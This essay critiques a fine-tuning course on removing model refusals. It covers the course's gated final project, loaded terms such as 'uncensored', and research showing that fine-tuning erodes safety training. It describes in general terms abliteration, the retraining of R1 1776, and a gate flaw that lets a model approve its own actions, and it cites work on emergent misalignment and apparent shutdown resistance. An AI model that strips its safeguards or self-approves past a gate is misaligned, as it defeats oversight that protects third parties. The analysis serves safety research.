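The course also teaches students to deploy a modified model only if they can name the method that removed its refusals and trace the model to a known base model. Otherwise, they should build their own. The course treats an anonymous download as untrusted code, since whoever altered the weights could have added a hidden behaviour, such as leaking data, and advertised the file as merely uncensored. It recommends studying Nous Research's Hermes 3 and Hartford's Dolphin because their makers documented what they did.

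This is good security advice, and it would rule out some of the available models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the accounts hosting modified models appear to belong mostly to individual developers and small teams, who don't have to identify themselves. But a model's documentation records only what its writer claims to have done, and reading it won't reveal a hidden behaviour. Building from a trusted base avoids that problem, but it means more people learn to remove refusals. The rule also protects only the deployer, not the people the deployer might harm.

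### The final project

In the 90-minute project *The Calibrated Uncensored Agent*, students reduce a model's refusals, build a gate, and record a demonstration in which the gate allows one legitimate action and blocks an illegitimate one. "Calibrated" means that a tested harness surrounds the modified model.

A submission has to meet three criteria. The modified model must refuse clearly fewer of 20 to 50 legitimate requests than the original did. The gate must block effectively all of 20 to 50 illegitimate actions, because "a 95% gate is a gate with a bug". The student must also write a one- to two-page defence covering what ability the model lost through the change, what the gate might miss, why the system is safe for its intended use and what would make it unsafe. Markers score five areas, each out of three points. A submission needs at least 12 of the 15 points to pass, with no area below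 two, and it fails regardless of its total if the gate leaks.

The project gives an example of a submission that would pass. In it, the model's refusal rate on legitimate requests falls from 55 to 8 percent, the gate blocks all 24 illegitimate actions, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems drops from 52.1 to 47.3. The written defence is the best part of the assignment, because students have to admit in it that the system would be dangerous without its gate.

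The marking is looser than the criteria suggest. A gate earns two points if the student measured its performance but did not document its gaps, and a written defence that is incomplete on limits also earns two, so a submission can pass with both faults. The project accepts a minimal gate that it describes as "not production-grade", while the web page for *The Calibrated Uncensored Agent* says the written defence "earns the right to deploy".

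The project also omits two useful measurements. Students don't have to count how often the gate blocks legitimate actions, which is a strange omission in a course about over-refusal. A gate that blocked nearly everything could score 100 percent as long as it allowed the one legitimate action in the demonstration. Students also don't have to check whether the modified model still refuses anything it should. A student who removed only the refusals that obstructed the job would get no extra credit, although that model would be safer if the gate missed a harmful action.

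The slides are inconsistent about how much removing safety training harms a model's performance. One slide gives the effect of abliteration on mathematics scores as ranging from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. A later slide, which helps students choose a method, gives a loss of 1.5 to 18.8. The written project and *Synthesis* both give the gain, so the later slide probably has the wrong sign. A student who relied on it would conclude that abliteration always does damage, but the other figures imply that it sometimes doesn't, at least in mathematics.

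### What 24 blocked actions prove

The model submission's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a gate lets through a fraction *p* of illegitimate actions. The chance that it blocks 24 in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 11.7 percent. At 95 percent confidence, a score of 24 out of 24 is therefore compatible with a gate that lets through up to 11.7 percent of illegitimate actions. The "95% gate" that the course calls buggy would get a perfect score on 24 tests about 29 percent of the time.

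More tests help, but slowly. A perfect score on 50 tests, the top of the project's range, rules out leak rates above 5.8 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes 299 tests without a failure.

This calculation overstates the gate's reliability, because it assumes the tests are a random sample of the actions the gate will check in use. If students write both the rules and the tests, the tests will mostly cover dangers they have already thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

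A gate has an advantage over a model because an expert can read its rules. For a tool with a short list of permitted actions, a careful reading may establish more than hundreds of tests would. The project's example gate shows why someone should read the rules. It looks for a human's approval among the details of the proposed action, which the model would normally write. Unless another part of the harness controls the approval entry, the model could approve its own action.

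### How much better must the gate be?

In the course, the gate is meant to make up for the lost refusals, but the course doesn't specify how reliable the gate must be. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports compliance rates of 19.2 percent for ordinary models and 80.0 percent for modified ones. If these rates are sound, they allow a rough estimate. In an agent, an unsafe request leads to a harmful action only if the model complies and the gate lets the action through. If the two failures are independent, the risk is the model's compliance rate multiplied by the gate's failure rate.

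If a gate leaks 10 percent of the time, about 1.9 percent of unsafe requests succeed with an ordinary model and 8.0 percent with a modified one. To bring the risk back to its earlier level, the gate could leak only 2.4 percent of the time. Whatever its original leak rate, the gate would have to leak about 4.2 times less (80.0 divided by 19.2). A student would need 124 tests without a failure to show a leak rate of 2.4 percent or less at 95 percent confidence, which is more than twice the project's maximum.

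The estimate is only a guide, because the study used 50 written requests and didn't test tool calls. The two failures also may not be independent. If the gate misses an action because it looks innocent, the model may also fail to refuse it. In that case the refusals added little, and the gate needs less improvement than estimated. But a model may also refuse what the gate misses, such as a permitted query for a plainly stated criminal purpose, and then the gate would need more.

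### Written answers and unverified operators

The gate in the final project checks whether the rules permit the tool, whether the target is in scope and whether a human has approved the action, but it doesn't check the model's answers. In four of the five uses, the user usually wants the text itself, such as attack code for the tester, advice for the doctor, analysis for the officer or a chapter for the novelist. If the modified model writes a workable plan for a poisoning, it makes no tool call, so the gate has nothing to block. The harness argument therefore works best for agents and applies poorly to the other uses.

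The course has a partial answer. *Synthesis* mentions that a gate can intercept messages as well as tool calls, and *Why Uncensored* adds human review and access controls for medical and legal work. Those could help, but judging a written answer is much harder than checking whether a target is on a list. Another course's final project, *Constitutional Safety Harness + Red-Team Range*, uses safety classifiers (models that recognise harmful text) and then has an automated agent attack the result in at least six ways. Classifiers can check answers, but they reintroduce some of what the Masterclass criticises about refusals, because they make statistical judgements by rules nobody can read.

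The course's argument also depends on the operator being authorised and accountable, and *Why Uncensored* asserts that "the harness provides both". A harness can check a login, but someone has to decide who gets one. In the final project, the student decides, and the example gate doesn't check the operator's identity. The marking scheme doesn't require a contract, a licence or an employer's consent.

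This may be tolerable for a hospital, because it already verifies its doctors' licences and keeps records, and patients can sue it. On a private laptop, one person chooses the model, writes the rules, approves the actions and can switch off the gate. The course's approach works well against an employee who asks a company's agent to do something forbidden, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous operator, because the modified model works just as well without the gate.

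## What do "uncensored", "calibrated" and similar words convey?

The final project in the Masterclass is titled *The Calibrated Uncensored Agent*. "Uncensored" implies that somebody had been suppressing speech, and "calibrated" implies that somebody has measured and adjusted the result. Readers can't learn from either word which requests the model will now answer. Most of the terms that people on both sides of the argument use for modified models have the same weakness, because they express approval or disapproval of the change but don't describe it.

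### "Uncensored"

Calling a model "censored" suggests that an authority is stopping people from saying or reading something, so removing the model's refusals looks like restoring a right. Heretic's developer equates safety training with censorship in the tool's description, which uses the phrase "censorship (aka 'safety alignment')". Labonne calls the Llama 3 chat models "heavily censored", then calls their refusals a safety feature in the next sentence.

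It is hard to say whose speech a refusal suppresses. When a model declines to write a phishing email, the user can still write one. The developer has declined to supply a text, as a printer might turn down a job. A defender of the word "uncensored" could answer that refusals also affect readers, because if most people get their information from a few companies' models, a subject that all of them refuse becomes hard to learn about. That worry is reasonable for history, medicine and politics, but it has little force for the phishing email, since refusing to write one doesn't keep anyone from an idea.

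"Uncensored" suggests that a model never refuses, but modified models differ a great deal. Some of the Llama 2 models that Arditi and colleagues edited still declined most harmful requests. *Obliterated models explained*, a guide for people choosing a model, warns that "uncensored", "unfiltered" and similar labels "are not a shared technical standard". It adds that such a model isn't necessarily more truthful, more capable or legally safer to deploy.

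*Why Uncensored* tries to fix the problem by giving the word two definitions, "legitimate" and "liability". Which one applies depends on whether the model passes the course's test of known origin, which doesn't measure behaviour. A well-documented model is therefore legitimate even if it answers every request, and an anonymous one is a liability even if it has lost only a few refusals.

### State censorship and safety refusals

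"Censorship" is the right word in the well-known case of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose developer trained it under constraints set by the state. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), it refuses questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's political status, or gives the party line. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version and found that in almost every refusal, the model's written reasoning stopped as soon as it began.

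Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original model avoided. It named the new version R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. The *R1 1776* model card describes the purpose as removing "Chinese Communist Party censorship". The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company targeted about 300 topics.

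Refusing to explain how to make nerve gas differs from refusing to discuss Tiananmen in who gets hurt if the model answers. A working recipe for nerve gas could kill strangers, while an honest account of Tiananmen embarrasses a government. Most requests fall clearly on one side of this distinction, but some are harder to place, since state censors also say they are protecting the public, and Western developers refuse some things mainly to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

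Tool makers may use "uncensored" for removing both political censorship and safety refusals because the engineering is similar. Developers teach a model both kinds of refusal through further training, and retraining or editing can weaken either. The moral case for removing one doesn't extend so easily to the other. Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 mentions only political censorship, not help with weapons or fraud. Most people outside the Chinese government would probably approve of R1 1776, but that isn't a reason to approve of a model that has lost its safety refusals, even if both are called "uncensored".

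Readers may also take "uncensored" to mean "accurate". Perplexity's card says that R1 1776 provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", and describes a test for which the company put together more than 1,000 examples in several languages. But human annotators and AI judges assessed only how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer, so a model could pass even if all its answers were wrong.

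*R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 for both censorship and factual accuracy. On 10,030 prompts that the original R1 censors, R1 1776 showed none of R1's censorship patterns. But two OpenAI models used as judges rated only about 42 percent and 38 percent of its answers as factually accurate. These figures are rough because the judges also make mistakes, but they are far below what the model card suggests.

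The label may not apply to every copy of a model. The website for *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports the surprising result that R1 1776 began refusing some topics the Party considers sensitive again in an 8-bit version, which is compressed to run on cheaper machines.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

In statistics, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence in each, about 80 will be correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident. Calibration is unrelated to refusal, so a model could be perfectly calibrated about chemistry and still help someone carry out a poisoning.

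"Calibrated" can also describe a refusal threshold set to fit the risk. Suppose a filter estimates the probability *p* that a request is malicious, where helping a malicious user does harm *H* and refusing an honest one does harm *B*. The expected harm is *pH* from answering and (1 − *p*)*B* from refusing, so the filter should refuse whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If helping a poisoner is 99 times as bad as turning away a chemist, the filter should refuse at any probability above 1 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for a villain's speech in a novel, it should refuse only above 50 percent. The filter's estimates must also be calibrated in the statistical sense, because a 1 percent threshold is useless if 20 percent of the requests rated at 1 percent are actually malicious.

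*Why Uncensored* comes close to this second meaning when it says that a model trained to refuse has "a faulty trip threshold", like a circuit breaker that cuts the power too early. An electrician would normally adjust or replace such a breaker, but the course removes it and relies on another one further down the line, in the harness.

The course's own use of "calibrated" is less clear. One of the five uses in *Why Uncensored* has the heading "Government and military calibrated compliance", but it appears in the module's learning objectives as "government/military compliance", apparently with the same meaning. The text under the heading mentions no probabilities, thresholds or measurements, and the module's nine-entry glossary doesn't include "calibrated".

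In the title of the final project, *The Calibrated Uncensored Agent*, "calibrated" refers to the tested harness. This is partly justified because a gate can restrict one tool more than another. But the project sets no target for what the model itself should still refuse, so a student could remove every refusal, put a good gate around the model and call the result calibrated. "Gated" would be more accurate and wouldn't carry the authority of a statistical term.

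### "Compliance"

In research on refusals, "compliance" usually means that a model did what the user asked, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* uses it as the opposite of "refusal". The word can also mean obeying rules, as it does in the name of a bank's compliance department. If a user asks for a forged prescription and the model writes one, the model has complied with the user but broken the developer's policy. A compliance rate of 100 percent could therefore be excellent or terrible, depending on whether it measures compliance with the policy or with harmful requests.

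In a CTC Sentinel article, Adam Hadley specifies that "compliance" means fulfilling the user's request, not obeying safety policy. He uses "hedged compliance" for answers that open with a refusal but then supply the full content. Counting every answer that contains "I can't" as a refusal would have misclassified these.

*Why Uncensored* uses "compliance" to mean both following regulations and obeying the user, without separating the two. It discusses "regulatory compliance" with American health privacy law, and complains about fiction that reads as if a "compliance department" had edited it. It then warns that a model that never refuses is "compliant" rather than safe. In the final project, students can choose to train their model "toward compliance". A manager who saw that phrase on a slide might well think the engineers were teaching the model to follow the rules. "Obedience" would be clearer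 but would sound less respectable.

### Surgery and neutrality

"Abliterated" is the most informative of the common labels because it points to a method. It combines "ablation", which researchers use for removing part of a system to see what changes, with "obliteration", which overstates the result because some refusals usually survive. The word's meaning is also getting looser. Hadley defines abliteration as removing a model's capacity to refuse and says there is no single method for it, so a reader can't be sure whether the maker of an "abliterated" model edited the weights or retrained them.

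Labonne's tutorial uses medical terms. Abliteration had lowered the model's scores on every benchmark, so Labonne trained it further to "heal" it, choosing a light method that "shouldn't lobotomize" it. The extra training recovered most of the lost performance, though not in mathematics. It wasn't meant to restore the refusals. Calling this model healed assumes that refusing was never part of its health, which is the point in dispute. "Lobotomize" is also a strange word for the risk of further training, because abliteration is much more like a lobotomy. It removes a targeted behaviour even though this does some damage to the rest of the model.

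*Why Uncensored* quotes Nous Research's description of its Hermes 3 model as "neutrally-aligned". A model that obeys every user is neutral only in the sense that it treats all users alike. It isn't neutral between a user who wants to harm someone and the person who would be harmed. Hermes 3 was also trained on examples that someone had to select, and then on preferences.

The makers of such models sometimes seem to assume that a model is impartial underneath its refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* rejects this view for R1, saying that R1's censorship is not "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core". More charitably, Nous Research may want a model that doesn't offer opinions of its own and takes its values from the user's instructions. That aim is coherent, but "user-directed" would describe it better than "neutral".

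### From heretics to managers

The older vocabulary is rebellious. Hartford didn't want his computer arguing with him. The name "Heretic" likens AI companies to a church, and "1776" likens the Chinese Communist Party to George III. The Masterclass, by contrast, talks about operational defects, audit trails and policy gates, and tells students not to remove refusals for the sake of "edge-factor". *Why Uncensored* uses the phrase "ungoverned, not liberated" to describe a modified model without a harness.

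Abliteration.ai tries to combine both styles in its slogan, "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." "Unrestricted" means that the vendor's model places no limits on the customer, and "not ungoverned" means that the customer can add some. The sample screen on *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* shows the gateway refusing to help someone harass a coworker, so the unrestricted product can refuse requests when a customer has told it to. Unlike "not ungoverned", "governed" would imply that rules are in force, whereas the gateway enforces only the rules a customer chooses to write.

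On the same website, the vendor promises to spare customers "refusal theater". The phrase echoes "security theatre", a name for precautions that look protective but achieve nothing. The website gives no evidence that this is true of refusals. Its keywords for search engines include "ai governance" and "ai audit logging" alongside "no filter ai" and "ai with no restrictions". The vendor evidently hopes to reach both corporate buyers and people who want a chatbot that never refuses.

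Managerial language has one advantage: it creates expectations. Customers can ask a company that advertises audit logs to produce them, whereas a label like "heretic" gives them nothing to ask for. The danger is that managerial language can make removing refusals sound routine, and readers may mistake the words for actual controls. For example, the term "authorised operator" may reassure them even when operators authorise themselves.

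Technical language has not simply replaced talk of censorship. Labonne's tutorial was already mostly technical in 2024, and Heretic still has its name and its references to censorship. The style probably depends as much on the intended reader as on the date. A hobbyist may enjoy the idea of defying censorship, but an engineer who needs a manager's approval is better off describing the work as repairing a defect.

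### "Stripped", "dangerous" and "guardrails"

Critics choose their words for effect too. Hadley writes of "stripped" and "de-guardrailed" models. "Stripped" suggests that the safety training has been removed cleanly and completely, but Hadley himself writes that abliteration isn't a clean excision. In one heading he claims that stripped models "comply with everything", which is true of only one of the two models tested, since the results were 89 and 100 percent.

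Alice, Schwartz's AI security company, likewise says that abliteration "strips" safety training and that modified models "enthusiastically" answered 96 to 100 percent of harmful requests. The models may well have sounded keen, as some did to Samuel Hunter, but the percentages only count answers. Alice sells protection against this kind of misuse, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat vivid, just as Abliteration.ai has one to make refusals look silly.

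"Dangerous" is a fair description of many of Alice's prompts, which include a request for help making a nerve agent for a terrorist attack. The word is less clear when applied to a model, because how dangerous a model is depends on whether its answers are correct, what else its user could find and what tools it controls. A small model that readily gives a useless recipe is disturbing, but it isn't dangerous in the same way as a large model that gives a correct one.

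Even the standard terms favor the developers' view. "Guardrail" implies a protection that no sensible person would want removed. "Safety training" implies that refusals make somebody safer, which is true when a model refuses to help a poisoner but not when it refuses to help a user kill a frozen program. If DeepSeek had described its political refusals as safety training, few people outside China would have accepted the term.

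### Do the words change people's judgement?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested what these words convey. Researchers could easily do so by showing people the same description of a model under the label "uncensored", "modified" or "stripped" and asking whether they would deploy it. The available evidence comes from experiments on free speech, social media and chatbot refusals.

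The closest study, *Who Can Say What?* (Weber, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024), showed 1,586 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a hateful post and a notice that a moderator had removed it. Some participants then saw the person who posted it complain that the removal violated free speech. These participants rated the removal 0.29 points less fair on a seven-point scale than people who saw no complaint. The complaint didn't detectably change how legitimate or biased they thought the decision was, and a different complaint, about political persecution, had no detectable effect at all.

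This suggests that talk of censorship can make a content rule seem somewhat less fair. But the participants read a whole complaint from someone whose post had disappeared, while "uncensored" is a single word on a download page, and no post disappears when a model declines a request. I would expect the label alone to have a smaller effect, though people may see it hundreds of times, which could strengthen it.

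Small changes in wording sometimes affect people's opinions. In a 1974 American survey, 65.8 percent of people said someone should be allowed to give a speech against religion, compared with 71.7 percent when the question mentioned "the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries in *Lack of replication or generalization?* (2022). The extra words raised approval by 2.8 percentage points in the United States, and also had an effect in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They made no significant difference in the other six countries, including Britain and France. The effect was larger where people valued freedom more, so "uncensored" may be a better advertisement in some countries than in others.

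The word "forbid" has a much larger effect. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes a 1941 American study in which 75 percent of people would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54 percent would "forbid" them. Silber and colleagues note that later researchers found the same pattern in 36 replications across ten countries. People seem reluctant to endorse a policy that is worded harshly, even when they would support the same policy in milder words. "Censor" is a harsher word than "decline", so it could plausibly lower support for refusals in the same way, though a survey question about government policy is very different from an engineer's choice of model.

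However, harsh wording doesn't simply push everyone in one direction. In three newer experiments with 655 people, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found that asking about forbidding something, rather than allowing it, made participants weigh the arguments more evenly and change their minds more readily. The topics were genetically modified crops, euthanasia and barbecues in public places.

The appeal of "uncensored" may also depend on the reader's politics. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on content moderation, cites a study by Shen and Rose in which right-leaning users objected to moderation as censorship, while left-leaning users complained that platforms applied their rules inconsistently. The word might attract the first group but leave the second indifferent or put them off.

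Experiments show that opinions about chatbot refusals are fairly easy to change, but these experiments vary what the chatbot writes, not what people call it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in users' ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people viewed refusals less negatively when the chatbot explained them, but the number of refusals made no clear difference overall. If this holds more widely, developers who want users to stop calling refusals censorship might do better to explain the refusals than to argue about the word.

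It is also unclear how far this applies to the people who deploy models. In the countries where the word "freedom" had an effect, Silber and colleagues found that the effect was weaker among highly educated people, who may have thought of free speech without being prompted. An engineer who has tested several modified models probably knows what "uncensored" means in practice and pays little attention to its connotations, while a manager who first sees the word on a model card has much less information to judge it by.

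## What warnings do teaching materials give, and what do they omit?

Labonne's 2024 tutorial is about 3,100 words long, much of it code. Two sentences cover the dangers of removing refusals, one about misuse and one about "ethical considerations". Together they come to 29 words, just under 1 percent of the article. Hartford writes more about these dangers in his 2023 post, but he ends by making the reader responsible for whatever happens. The Masterclass goes further than either.

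The table covers five risks. "Unknown origin" is the risk that a stranger has hidden something in a downloaded model.

| Risk | Labonne | Hartford | LLM Fine-Tuning Masterclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by others | One clause | Concedes that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, but sets no limit for his own models | Forbids deployment without a tested gate |
| Legal exposure | Nothing | Notes that alignment protects companies; tells readers they are responsible | Requires an authorised operator; mentions health privacy law |
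| Lost ability | Measured, reported and partly repaired | Nothing | Gives figures, though one slide contradicts another |
| Unknown origin | Nothing | Nothing | Tells students to trace the model or build their own |
| Harm to third parties | Nothing beyond the clause on misuse | Only implied, by comparing a model to a knife | Mostly indirect, through the actions that the gate must block |

At least one tutorial, Ganglani's 2026 guide, covers the law. Hartford and Labonne don't warn about models of unknown origin, which is partly excusable because they teach readers to make a model themselves. But both also link to finished models, and anyone who downloads one is trusting a stranger's file.

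### Warnings about memory and storage

Both writers give useful warnings about technical problems, telling readers what can go wrong just before it matters and what to do about it, but Hartford's advice on safety is "Enjoy responsibly." Labonne cautions that using too many examples can fill the computer's memory, and explains how the tutorial avoids this. Hartford tells readers to get plenty of storage because running out 20 hours into the job "really sucks", and he writes "PLEASE NOTE" in capitals before describing a bug that could make them lose the finished model.

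In the tutorial, Labonne used two sets of benchmarks to measure how much ability the model had lost. For refusals, Labonne checked only that the model would answer four harmful test requests before publishing it. The tutorial has no step for finding out what else the model will now help with, or whether it still refuses anything.

Hartford demonstrates the change by asking the model for the worst insults it can think of. This makes the change look funny, and one reader complains in the comments that Hartford never revealed the insult. It would look less funny if he had tried the questions about bombs and methamphetamine that he mentions at the start of the post. He also tells anyone who outright opposes uncensored models that they "aren't a very interesting, nuanced, or complex person" and should move along. From then on he assumes that everyone still reading agrees with him and needs no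 warning.

### A demonstration for trainees

Guézennec, the French trainer, compares answers from Claude and the modified model Dolphin in front of a class, which doesn't require anyone there to alter a model. His article also covers what people lose when they remove the guardrail, though it is partly a practical guide to running a modified model on a modest PC.

The demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because Claude and Dolphin come from different developers and differ in much more than their refusals. Dolphin may give a worse answer because it is a smaller model, and Anthropic may have filters around Claude that the trainees can't see. A fairer test would compare a modified model with the model it came from. It would also help to include a harmless question that the ordinary model wrongly refuses, since trainees who see only a dangerous question may conclude that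 refusals are always right.

In *Test d'une IA non censurée*, written for the French technology site Clubic, Golberg (2026) put dangerous requests to a supposedly uncensored model running on a local machine, and it answered with complete confidence. The headline calls the model docile but dangerous. This is one journalist's test of one model, and a confident answer can still be wrong. But the test gives readers some idea of what using such a model is like, which a mention of "ethical considerations" does not.

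### Lambert's call for harmless open models

By 2023, some people who released uncensored models were attaching disclaimers to them. In June of that year, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that disclaimers weren't enough. *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* cites Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a relative of the models in Hartford's post. Its tagline described the model as a training demonstration that could produce harmful outputs, but Lambert expected people to deploy such models anyway once they were good enough.

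Lambert complained that open-source developers competed on helpfulness, meaning how well a model does what the user wants, and neglected harmlessness. The popular leaderboards encouraged this because they measured only helpfulness, and he worried that businesses in a hurry would use them to choose models. He proposed adding tests of bias, fairness or alignment. He also wanted the open-source community to take up red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers, because private companies did almost all of it at the time.

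Lambert hoped the results would look like a scorecard. Developers can finish working through an agreed list of dangers, whereas they can keep trying to move up a ranking indefinitely. He also suggested that Hugging Face might offer safety training as a service before people uploaded their models, though he admitted this was technically hard.

Lambert saw some logic in what the makers of uncensored models were doing. Anthropic had described making a model helpful first and harmless afterwards, and deleting refusals from the training examples resembles the first step. But he doubted that it was done in the same spirit, and he thought open-source developers were a long way from the second step.

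One reader replied that anyone who disliked Lambert's scheme would host their models elsewhere. The reader pointed out that people disagree about what "harmless" means and thought the disclaimer on an uncensored model was there only for legal liability. Lambert conceded in the comments on Interconnects that he hadn't fully stated his own positions on the values involved.

A scorecard would help a business that wants a safe model but can't tell which ones are safe, though it wouldn't stop anyone determined to publish or use a harmful one. A disclaimer that a model "can produce harmful outputs" doesn't help that business much, because every model can to some degree.

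### Weakening refusals by accident

Hartford's and Labonne's readers know that they are removing refusals, but other people do it unintentionally. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes three kinds of experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Afterwards the models would help with many harmful requests that the examples hadn't covered. In the second, the researchers used between 10 and 100 examples that weren't openly harmful but encouraged the model to do as it was told. Moderation tools didn't flag these examples, and the models again lost much of their safety training. In the third, the researchers used popular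 datasets with nothing harmful in them, and the safeguards still weakened, though less. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, described this last effect as a slow degrading of the filters.

An ordinary fine-tuning course most needs to mention the result for harmless data, because people who train on such data have no reason to expect it. Neither Hartford nor Labonne mentions this result.

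Later research has found stranger side effects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* adds that the problem can be hard to detect from the training examples alone. Specialists didn't foresee this effect, so a beginner won't either unless somebody mentions it.

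The Stanford brief is now partly out of date. It argued that fine-tuning services made closed models nearly as risky as open ones, and it urged policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, now carries a notice that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. A developer can't cut off fine-tuning this way once a model's weights are public.

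OpenAI's guide rightly tells developers to set up tests before they train anything. It recommends setting aside some of the training data for these tests, with roughly the same mix of requests. A firm that trains on questions about invoices will therefore also test on questions about invoices, and won't find out whether the model has become more willing to help with fraud. The safety section comes near the end, after the instructions for trying out the finished model, and developers are supposed to follow its advice before launching a product. The guide sets a minimum of ten training examples, the same number that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in the Stanford experiment.

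Microsoft relies less on what its customers read. Its introductory fine-tuning tutorial doesn't list safety among the four things to learn, which are choosing data, running the job, deploying and evaluating the model, and cleaning up afterwards. But Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models that customers could fine-tune, describes two automatic checks. The first scans the training examples for harmful content and stops the job if it finds too much. The second holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if too many of the model's answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails. Microsoft also runs a safety evaluation on a partly trained model when a customer pauses a job and wants to use the result.

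The second check addresses the Stanford researchers' finding that harmless-looking examples can still produce a harmful model. However, it covers violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, while the Stanford models also helped with malware, which doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories. Still, customers can't skip the check the way they can overlook a warning.

Microsoft can enforce this only because the model stays on its own machines. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home will hear about the risk only from a teacher or a tutorial, if at all. Nobody appears to have surveyed how many mainstream fine-tuning courses mention it.

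### Harmful models in safety courses

AI safety courses also use models that behave badly, but their students try to explain the behaviour. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator, trains people who want to do technical safety research. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from February 2026, describes exercises on small models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Students learn to grade the models' answers automatically and try to steer their behaviour. In one exercise, students work out why a steering experiment failed. In another set, they learn to check whether a model that seems to resist shutdown has a sinister motive or is, in the announcement's words, "just being really dumb".

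These cautions are about drawing the wrong conclusion. The announcement doesn't discuss whether a student might misuse the models, so it gives less warning about misuse than Labonne does. The danger is probably smaller, because the exercises use models that other people have already published, and the students' goal is an explanation. However, the announcement invites people to write material on training such models from scratch.

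In the final project week of an earlier ARENA course, students Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced the finding that training a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave more broadly, and then tested how easily they could reverse the effect. A reader of their write-up, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, objected that they had not included training on unrelated text as a control. It might have worked just as well, since their last round of training might have made the model forget its bad behaviour without teaching it anything good. Hartford and Labonne mostly show their readers whether the model now answers, which is much easier than showing why.

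For a project at ARBOx, a safety research bootcamp, Kalupahana, Ravojt and Sinha tested the hypothesis that an ordinary model and its "uncensored" version are identical apart from the refusal direction. When they removed that direction from the ordinary model, its predictions came very close to those of the uncensored one. But they also found another difference, connected with whether a prompt asked the model to list something or to create something. An uncensored model may therefore differ slightly from the original in more than its refusals.

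BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, teaches the limits of safety training directly. *Technical AI Safety*, a participant's summary of its six-week course in 2025, lists those limits alongside the main training methods. Students learn that safety training is both useful and fragile, whereas Labonne mentions the fragility only in the conclusion.

The two kinds of teaching sometimes overlap. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, Bowen, Gleave and Cundy offer software that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, which requires removing them. The purpose is good, since a developer ought to know the added danger before publishing a model's weights. But the toolkit is open source, and people may download it for other purposes.

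### Permission in penetration testing

The Masterclass's first example of an authorised operator is the penetration tester. Penetration-testing courses generally tell students to get written consent before they touch a system. The document names the systems they may attack, the dates, the methods and a person to call if something breaks. Consent matters legally because Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States make unauthorised access a crime, so whether a command is legal can depend on permission. Students practise on machines set up for them to break into.

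Penetration testing differs from removing a model's refusals mainly in who gives consent. A company that hires a tester owns the system and will suffer if the test goes wrong, so it can meaningfully consent. A person who removes a model's refusals at home already controls that copy of the model, but the people its answers might hurt, such as scam victims, are strangers who can't be asked. A penetration test also ends on an agreed date, while a published modified model may stay in use for years.

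Companies could still borrow the practice. Before an engineer altered a model, a manager could sign a page stating which model it was, what it was for, who could use it, when the permission expired and who could switch the model off. This would take little effort, and it would prevent engineers from authorising themselves, which the Masterclass's final project allows. It wouldn't affect hobbyists, who have no manager. Penetration-testing courses have a similar problem, because they can't control what their students do afterwards and many attack tools are free to download, but they do teach students the rule.

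### Do warnings change what people do?

Hartford's closing line about knives, cars and lighters is true but incomplete. Someone who commits fraud with a model is responsible for the fraud, but the person who made and published the model may share that responsibility. The line mainly shifts blame to users, and it gives readers who accept it no reason to do anything differently. When a model has "uncensored" in its name, a notice about harmful outputs may even advertise it.

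*Can Persuasion Break AI Safety?* (2025), a student project written for a BlueDot course, contains both a disclaimer and a real precaution. It opens with a statement that the research is "solely for academic and educational purposes", which protects the writers. They also share their code only on request because some of the content was sensitive. This is a small obstacle, but it lets them refuse requests from strangers.

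In framing its examples, the Masterclass also combines a disclaimer with advice students can act on. The *Dolphin / Hermes* module presents two families of uncensored models as "engineering, not advocacy", then repeats the course's rule about harnesses.

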